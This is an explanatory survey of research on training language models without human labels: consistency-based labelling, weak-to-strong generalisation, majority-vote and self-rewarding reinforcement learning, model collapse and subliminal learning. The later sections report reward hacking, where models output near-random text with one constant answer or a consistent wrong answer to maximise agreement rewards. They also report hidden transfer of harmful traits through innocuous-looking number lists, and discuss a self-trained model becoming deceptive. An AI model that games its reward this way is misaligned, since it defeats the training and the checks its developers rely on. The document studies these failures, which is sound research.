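The correct labels beat the reversed ones because correct arithmetic is a more familiar pattern than consistently wrong arithmetic. The mixed labels follow no pattern. Labelling everything true is the most predictable choice, since the model only has to repeat a word. The penalty for contradictions is supposed to rule it out, but with $\alpha$ at 50 the penalty is too small here. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, which gives the last row a score of −14.3, still above the −21.1 for the correct labels. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

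Even 20 claims have more than a million possible labellings, too many to try them all. The search works as follows:

1. It labels a few claims at random, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, which may already have a label, so earlier mistakes can be corrected.
3. It gives the claim whichever label the model finds most likely in view of all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent combinations for those two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
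5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $\delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and declines.

At the start, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. Once $T$ has fallen to 1, the chance is 0.7%. Keeping some of these changes early helps the search escape a bad set of starting labels. In one test, the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately.

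ICM removes human judgements from this stage of training, but people still supply the questions, the task description and the rules for what counts as a contradiction.

### Results against correct labels and crowd-workers' labels

The main tests used Llama 3.1 base models and 2,000 to 2,600 training claims per task. In the maths task, the model judged whether a solution to a school problem was right. In the truthfulness task, it judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In the helpfulness task, which came from the Alpaca dataset, it chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The scores are percentages of correct judgements on new examples.

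| Task | Before training | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Crowd-workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths checking | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Truthfulness | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Helpfulness | 50 | 68.0 | – | 65.5 |

With ICM's labels, the model scored within about one percentage point of its score with correct labels on both tasks that had them. On helpfulness, ICM's labels beat the crowd-workers' labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 of 933 test comparisons. Each crowd-worker label came from one person, while the test counted the majority view of four people as correct, so ICM may have gained some of its lead by avoiding the quirks of individual annotators.

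The researchers also replaced some of ICM's labels at random to produce sets that were equally accurate but less coherent. Models learned less from these sets. Mistakes that fit the model's existing idea of the task seem to do less harm than random ones.

### The author-gender test

Another task tests directly whether human labels can limit a model's performance. The model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one the man wrote. The bloggers had stated their own gender, which provides the answer key. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study a skill the model already had, and say they were not trying to improve it.

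The human baseline came from five native English speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing. They labeled about 60% of 100 test pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. On the 48 pairs that served as examples for the model, only 53.8% of their labels were correct. The model reached 79.7% accuracy with ICM's labels, 80.5% with the correct labels, and less than either with the annotators' labels.

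So the model outperformed the people who labelled its examples, and their labels prevented it from using a skill it had. This is good evidence that imitation keeps a model near its annotators' level, although the model saw the human labels as examples in its prompt and did not train on them. But the annotators' labels held it back because they were nearly random. The correct labels also came from people, the bloggers themselves, and the model did at least as well with those as with its own, so a developer who could ask the bloggers would not need ICM.

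The comparison also provides little evidence about experts, since none of the five annotators specialized in identifying authors. The task cannot produce knowledge that nobody had, because every blogger knew the answer.

A 2026 replication by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, suggests that the base model was better and ICM less important than first reported. The base model scored about 75% with no examples, ten points more than in the original study, and about 78% with correct labels. In the replication, the model was already some 15 points ahead of the annotators with no examples and no ICM, an advantage that came from pretraining, as with BrainBench.

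### An assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues then applied ICM to the training of a chatbot. ICM first labelled 6,000 comparisons from the data used to train Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 examples, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model chose the right reply 75.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

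The team used each reward model to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies, and no person compared them. Both assistants were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

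A revised version of the paper replaces this experiment with one on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. There, the assistant trained without human labels no longer outperformed its counterpart but matched it on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

The reward models in the revised version show the same change. With 5,000 training pairs, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but underperformed them on Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult sets of questions, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels scored 66%. If human labels limit stronger models more, ICM should have had the advantage on Sonnet rather than Haiku. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks in question, which these experiments could not test.

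### What the replication found

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code but did not get the published results. On the helpfulness task, the share of correct labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. On author gender, it peaked near 65% and fell to about 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings were the same. Someone using ICM for its intended purpose would have no correct labels to check against, so they could not tell when to stop the search.

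The replication team then tested simpler methods on the same data. Putting two examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, but the examples demonstrate the task and the answer format, which the base models had apparently not inferred from the instructions. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which made Llama likely to continue with a number instead of "True" or "False".

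A better simple method used the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and corrected contradictions after each round. This closed 83–100% of the gap with prompting alone, and 91–99% with fine-tuning. ICM's elaborate search may therefore add little. The search is also slow, because checking one new label means recomputing the probability of every existing label.

A separate problem with the truthfulness score is that ICM used some information from the answer key, though it was supposed to use none. Its rule for that task treated two answers to a question as consistent if they got the same label and the answer key also gave them the same label. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are four of the proposed answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. All four are wrong, so the rule required them to share a label.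 If a model labeled London false because it is a capital, it could then label Saint Petersburg false too, even without any information about that city.

The most important difference appeared when the team used about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000. Models trained on correct labels improved by about ten points, while those trained on their own labels mostly did not improve, and some fell almost to chance. The team did not run ICM itself at this size. Their explanation is that training on a small set of labels mainly draws out what a model knows, whereas training on a large set adds new knowledge, which the model's own labels don't contain.

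### Consistent but wrong

ICM's score rewards labels that follow a pattern the model recognises, whether or not the labels are true. Several patterns may fit the same claims. For example, the labels could consistently match what most people believe, or what one political party believes.

The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling all maximise coherence, exactly or approximately, where coherence is the probability that the model assigns to all its answers together. This should succeed if the model's initial probabilities closely approximate the process that produces the real answers. If the model initially assigns high probability to a popular misconception, maximising coherence will favour that misconception.

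In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests around this weakness. They took maths problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation instead, and by less than two when its tense was changed. The methods seem to have picked up whichever feature stood out most to the model, and a person's opinion stands out more than extra punctuation.

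Another test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate answer keys for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether each statement was accurate, nearly every method produced labels that were coherent but matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

The researchers also tried training data that was almost all of one kind, as it would be if attacks were rare. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The best result, 87%, came from a 70-billion-parameter model with a classifier trained instead on labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger, a much easier task. A few labels that people can easily get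 right were more useful here than none, although the same approach reached only 67% with a smaller model.

A third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. Every method was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths, so a user could not have relied on confidence to tell which labels reflected the model's knowledge.

Canavan and colleagues tested repeated self-labelling as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, along with methods that read an answer from the model's internal activity. They did not test ICM itself, and none of their methods involved fine-tuning. ICM might do somewhat better, but it has no feature that would make it select true labels over labels that fit a more prominent pattern. The failures would also go unnoticed, because such a method is needed when nobody can check the labels.

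### Keeping the flawed labels: weak-to-strong generalisation

Another approach keeps the fallible supervisor and asks the model to see past its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

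$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. With the weakest supervisor, adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident even when it disagrees with a label raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and on the human preference data behind ChatGPT the student recovered only about 10%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the accompanying announcement, acknowledges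 that the confidence method did not work on preference data.

Like ChessFormer, these students outperformed the source they imitated. With unlimited labels, though, a student should end up copying its supervisor, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between the two models was large. The student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which cites similar evidence from other training studies, adding labels from the weaker model eventually removes the student's advantage, even when the student is much more capable.

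One remedy is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that student models trained only on a trusted subset of the weak labels did almost as well on general knowledge, maths and chess puzzles as those trained on correct labels.

Preference data remains difficult. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including a form of unsupervised elicitation, and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. A team of Claude agents then searched for better methods and recovered 97%. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so correct labels guided the choice of method even though the student never trained on them. When the researchers applied another of the agents' best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own preference data, the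 result improved by half a point, which could be chance.

Burns and colleagues list two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their version of it. First, a model may find human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's mistakes, because pretraining text is full of human ones. Second, pretraining text also contains many examples of people doing the test tasks well, so the student had already been trained on the kind of performance the experiment elicited. Most tasks have no written examples of superhuman performance, so a model's superhuman knowledge, if it has any, may be harder to elicit. The second concern applies equally to ICM.

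### Labels that convey wishes

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and always labeled that poem as the better one, to match the taste of an imagined reader who loves poems about the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because what the model had learned about good poems was unrelated to this reader's taste.

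When a label records a fact, such as whether a sum is correct, the model's own label may be more accurate than the annotator's. But a label on a poem can record what the annotator wants, and the annotator is the authority on that. If nothing in the model's training text depends on that preference, the model's own labels cannot reveal it, however consistent they are.

Many wishes are widely shared, though, and people often write about them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. It agreed with the human answers at least 81% of the time on all four models, about as often as models fine-tuned on human labels, or more often. It did worst at comparing how pleasant two outcomes were, where two of the smaller models reached only 60%. The test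 treated crowd-workers' opinions as the correct answers, so a model could match human judgement on it but not surpass it.

What people want also differs between groups. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries, or supporters of different American parties, would answer survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples, a Llama model predicted the most common answer 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% with real survey answers as examples.

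Some failures don't show in the averages. For Nigeria, ICM gave no significant improvement over simply asking the model, perhaps because Nigerians wrote little of its training text. The researchers then supplied real answers to the four questions on which the model was least certain, and accuracy rose by about 33 points to 70%. With answers to four randomly chosen questions instead, it was 42%. Such a large effect from four answers needs to be replicated, especially because the team had picked the three countries with the lowest scores, which would tend to improve on a second attempt anyway. Still, the result suggests that a little human input is valuable where training text is scarce.

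In these experiments, a person also had to name the group. ICM can produce one coherent set of labels for Democrats and another for Republicans, so coherence is no reason to prefer one set over the other when training an assistant. Mahbub and colleagues add that patterns in text are only a proxy for what people value.

The difference between facts and wishes matters most when a model disagrees with a label. Suppose an annotator prefers the shorter of two replies about a medicine, and the model is confident that the longer one is better. The model should overrule the annotator if the short reply gives the wrong dose, but not if the annotator simply wants a short reply. The confidence term in weak-to-strong training strengthens the model's own view in both cases, and ICM doesn't use the annotator's labels. Wen and colleagues therefore expect that when developers use ICM for alignment, people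 will still write the principles the model should follow and check that it has understood them as intended.

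## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its own judgements

ICM labels a fixed set of examples and then trains a model on them. A developer can also have a model keep judging its own answers during training, so that each update changes both how it answers and how it judges. The simplest way to judge is by majority vote among the model's answers to the same question.

### Majority voting as a reward

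The model answers a question several times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards every attempt that reached that answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give each attempt a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model makes nine independent attempts that are each right with probability $p$. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

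$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

The vote is right 73% of the time if $p$ is 60%, but only 27% of the time if $p$ is 40%. With 99 attempts, these figures become about 98% and 2%. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever answer already leads. When a question has many possible answers, as in Abreu and colleagues' test with simulated experts, the right answer can win with a lower $p$ because the wrong votes are split.

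Chen and colleagues had a three-billion-parameter model write its own problems and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Rewarding the model only for formatting its answers correctly raised the scores to 82.6% and 55.3%. Much of the gain on equations therefore didn't require majority voting.

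### R-Zero: harder questions, worse labels

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of a base model against each other. The Challenger writes maths questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

less a penalty for writing similar questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The researchers kept only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agreed, and trained the Solver to give the most common answer.

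In this design, a question that divides the Solver's votes can teach it a lot if the label is right, but a label from a divided vote is also the least reliable. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and checked their labels against GPT-4o's answers. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. The questions were getting harder, since the first-round Solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round questions.

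The Solver improved anyway. With Qwen3-4B, its average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6% to 49.9% after three rounds, then fell in the fourth. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues used Gemini to check the labels and compared R-Zero with a version in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Maths score, two models (%) | Correct labels, two models (%) | Maths score, one model (%) | Correct labels, one model (%) |
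|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

The single model peaked after one round and had worse labels throughout. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Separating the roles delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Wrong labels cannot fully explain the decline. A version with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the version with 4 billion was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suggest that training the model only on its own output also made that output less varied.

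R-Zero's labels worked nearly as well as human ones in this experiment. Training on human-labelled problems averaged 50.6% on the same seven tests, and training on both kinds of data averaged 51.0%. Self-labelling is therefore a useful supplement, but these results don't suggest that human labels were limiting the model.

### The reward rises while accuracy collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on human-written questions without the answers. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for agreeing with the majority. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training with an answer key.

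The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition-maths website. On this set, test accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The researchers found that the outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Because all the attempts agreed, they all earned the full reward. Longer training on one of the other sets ended the same way.

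Rewarding a model for consistent answers allows reward hacking, because a model that always answers "7" gets a perfect score. Learning to do that may be easier than learning to solve hard problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder form, in which the model's reasoning stayed largely intact but it put a wrong, consistent answer in the box at the end. The model's scores on other kinds of task hardly changed.

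Other rewards based on a model's own confidence fail too. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues tested five such rewards, including majority voting, and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every run improved at first and declined later, and the most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the answers became very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. When the reward favoured low average uncertainty, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only one of its models, one specialised in maths, stayed stable under long training with majority votes.

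Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a held-out 1% of the problems, for which they had answers. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test, so a small answer key was enough.
- They took all the labels from the original model before training began. The model then had no way to raise its reward by changing the labels, and it did about as well as with fresh votes.
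- They trained on the easiest third of the problems, which greatly delayed the collapse. Choosing problems by how strongly the votes agreed worked without an answer key.

Training on very few problems also helps prevent reward hacking. In experiments by He and colleagues, all runs lasted 600 steps. Those with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. With few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each. All attempts then earn the same reward, which leaves nothing more to learn, as when R1-Zero solved a problem every time. Voting can therefore be a safe way to adapt a model to a small set of questions, but the training stays stable because the model stops learning.

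### Models that grade their own replies

Voting requires short answers that a program can match. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model instead judged its own replies to open-ended requests. It wrote several replies to each request and scored them, and DPO trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The improved model wrote and judged the next round.

Their reason resembled the second premise of the argument against annotation, that people cannot reliably judge work better than their own. They wrote that superhuman systems would need "superhuman feedback", and that a reward model trained on human preferences may never get past human level. A separate, frozen reward model also cannot improve during training, but a model that judges itself might.

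Over three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got better at following instructions and at judging. It scored higher than versions of Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model compares models' replies. That was a strong result in January 2024, but the leaderboard does not measure whether replies are better than an expert's.

Later work found that the gains run out. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applied the recipe to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for four rounds. Its win rate rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4% and 34.9% in the first three rounds, but only to 35.5% in the fourth. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judged Llama 3 model dropped from 21.8% in the second round to 16.9% in the third. The paper describes this as a known problem and suggests that reusing the same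 requests may have contributed to it.

Another possible cause is that the judge's preferences drift. If the judge slightly favours confident replies, the next model writes more of them, and may favour them even more strongly when it acts as judge. *Meta-Rewarding* tried to improve the judge by having the model assess its own judgements, though it trained on these assessments only in the first two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding also did poorly in mathematics, and proposes judging one reasoning step at a time so that the judge has less to check at once.

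### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, applied self-judgement to long research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Their method, MASS, tries to get better work from the model by organising copies of it into a team:

1. The model writes a workflow, a plan that gives each copy a role, states what it must report back and sets the order of work.
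2. The copies carry out the task. The model compares the result with the best one so far and revises the workflow.
3. After several revisions, the team runs the best workflow 18 times. The model ranks the results and trains on the records of the top 15, with the workflow removed from the prompt.
4. The trained model repeats the process.

The researchers completed two cycles with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training, judged the results on three new tasks. They preferred the trained model's work to the original's in 53.9% of decided comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two.

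Results on public benchmarks were less consistent. Scores rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%. The trained model also wrote less, so its score per output token on the four research benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's.

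The model also became a better judge, although the training records contained only attempts at the tasks. Its agreement with the outside judges, two other language models, rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. This is the best evidence so far that a self-teaching loop can improve its own feedback, but a mistake that all three models share would count as a success.

Self-judgement probably contributed less than the name suggests. The judge rejected only 3 of 18 runs, so most of the useful signal must have come from the workflows. Before training, the model delegated work to a copy of itself in 1 of 110 attempts without a workflow, and after two cycles it did so in 87. It had largely learned to do unprompted what it could already do when told. The tasks also involved running real code on real data, which gave the judge more concrete evidence to assess than an essay would.

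Two cycles are too few to rule out drift, since self-rewarding models were still improving at that stage. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using one model in every role may reinforce that model's errors. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues conclude that existing studies have not shown reliably accelerating self-improvement, and name feedback quality as one of the main constraints.

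### Sharpening

He and colleagues explain the early gains and the later losses by the same mechanism. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the leading answer to a question, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the current model. The policy that maximises the majority reward gives that answer with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

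This multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is right. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one update, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but by less.

Training a model on its own judgements can make it concentrate on answers it already preferred, which researchers call sharpening. He et al. trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the training only made the model more confident in its initial preference. In the other three, it corrected the model's main answer twice and made it wrong once.

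The link with the chess experiment is close. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the answer's own probability. Under the same kind of penalty, the best new policy satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, which is the same as halving the temperature. This kind of training makes permanent the gain that ChessFormer got from a low temperature. Like voting, it can remove occasional mistakes, but it cannot teach the model an answer it never gives.

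### The gap between checking and generating

Self-training can do better if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Suppose its attempts are right with probability $p$, and its own check accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

When a model trains only on the answers it accepts, the training set has a higher share of right answers than the model's raw output exactly when the model accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time, and accepts 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, gets a training set that is 67% right. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the set is still 40% right, and training on it teaches the model nothing about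 correctness.

The advantage can also run out. If the check always gives the same result for the same answer, a model that has learned to produce only accepted answers will pass its own check every time. A second round then cannot identify the third of its answers that are still wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues credit Song and colleagues with formalising this difference as the generation-verification gap. The gap is large in programming, where running a test is easier than writing the program, so Chen and colleagues had the model write tests for its coding problems. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. Checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, so for arithmetic they used voting, which has to create a gap by pooling many attempts.

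In a study by He and colleagues, a model judged whether its own answers were correct in Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit their weaknesses, but they then recovered, and the share of puzzles it really solved kept rising. A base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and rose from above 60% to above 80%. The earlier tuning seems to have made the judge more dependable.

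Countdown is a favourable case because checking an answer takes only a few sums. But if a model lacks knowledge it needs to write an essay on the causes of a war, it still lacks that knowledge when it judges the essay.

### Why wrong votes can still help

He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which its favoured answers were mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The sharpening account doesn't explain this improvement, because it covers only one question at a time and implies that training on a wrong majority should only do harm.

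*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each update combines the effects of hundreds of problems on shared parameters, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The damage therefore depends on whether the wrong labels push in a common direction. If 77 problems in a batch have wrong labels that each push with a strength of 1, the combined push is 77 when they all push the same way, but only about 9, the square root of 77, when their directions are unrelated.

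The researchers measured how closely the direction of updates based on faulty labels matched that of the update based on correct labels, with 1 meaning the same direction. Updates based on majority-vote labels scored about 1 on five models. The score also stayed at about 1 when the researchers changed 20% of the correct labels at random. It fell to 0.29 when they changed the same share using a rule that marked long right answers wrong and short wrong answers right. When the rule changed 31% of the labels, the score was −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

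Voting should therefore work better on maths problems, where mistakes tend to differ from one answer to the next, than on subjects with a widespread misconception. This also limits how much voting can help a model surpass human level, because its answers are likely to share errors copied from human text.

Even in maths, correct labels led to larger gains over time than majority labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on a standard test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct ones.

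Wilson and colleagues recommend training on new and varied questions labelled by the current model. They found that labels from the frozen original model produced far less of the useful update, which conflicts with Shafayat and colleagues' success with such labels. A model may learn more from the current model's labels in the short run, while the original's labels may be safer over a long run, but nobody has compared the two under the same conditions for long enough to say.

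### Model collapse

"Model collapse" usually means the decline in quality when models are trained on text generated by earlier models, which can happen without any reward. Some researchers also use the term for the failures of majority voting. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a training set for the next model, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits of different colours.

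Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in a share $q$ of texts and a model generates $n$ texts, the chance that none of them contains the fact is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a fact appears in one text in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts will miss it 37% of the time. A later model trained only on a sample that misses the fact cannot recover it. Errors also build up, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

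Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version that kept 10% of the original text in every generation, and it deteriorated much less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues built on this idea in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024. They argued that developers do not throw away old data when they add new data. In a simple regression model, replacing the data each time makes the error caused by noise grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error after $n$ generations is at most

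$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times its level in the first. The $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data at that point, so later batches add less and less error. Experiments with small language models trained on children's stories showed the same contrast.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The same year, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Accumulating synthetic data alongside real data can stop errors from growing without limit, but the model may still end up worse than one trained on the same amount of real text.

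Practice in 2026 supports the milder view. The K2 Team produced synthetic text at very large scale, and its models did not collapse. But developers who use such text also filter it and mix it with human writing, so their success does not show that a closed loop would be safe. Feng and colleagues argued in 2025 that selecting synthetic data with a verifier can prevent collapse even if the verifier is imperfect, which is another case where checking is easier than generating.

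For methods such as Autonomous Learning, returning to the original textbook should help preserve its rare facts, but it does not remove wrong answers the model has written about the book. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far findings about imitation apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its outputs.

### Subliminal learning

A model's output can also carry traits that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, from 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number list and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training.

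Models also passed on harmful traits. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it write number lists and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model, trained on the remaining lists, gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from ordinary models.

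The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggests that the lists contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the common starting point by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, and the overlap of this movement with the teacher's change is

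$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So if the training steps are small, imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. This doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer, but several did in the experiments.

Self-teaching provides the condition this requires, because the teacher and the student are versions of one model. Suppose a developer finds that a self-trained model has become deceptive, and goes back to the original base model but reuses the reports that the faulty version wrote. Filtering the reports for deceptive content might not be enough. It is safer to discard everything the faulty version wrote, or to have a model from a different family write the material. The second option gives up self-teaching, along with the benefit that Lin and colleagues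 found when a model studied its own notes.

### When nobody can check the answers

Shafayat and colleagues recognised the collapse because they had an answer key. Without one, the reward curve would have looked like a success. Some signs of collapse are visible without a key, such as the model suddenly moving away from its original version or giving the same answer to unrelated questions. These signs reveal the crudest failures, but they would not reveal a model that gives sensible, varied answers and has grown confident in the wrong ones. For example, a model might start with a probability of 60% on its leading answer to each of two questions, and be right on only one. After sharpening, it gives both answers a probability of 97%, and a user can no longer use its confidence to judge which one to doubt.

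Indicators that seem to work without labels may depend on them. He et al. propose measuring how many steps a model can train on majority-vote rewards before it collapses, as a way to predict with little compute how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They write that this needs no labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones, and calculating that requires labels.

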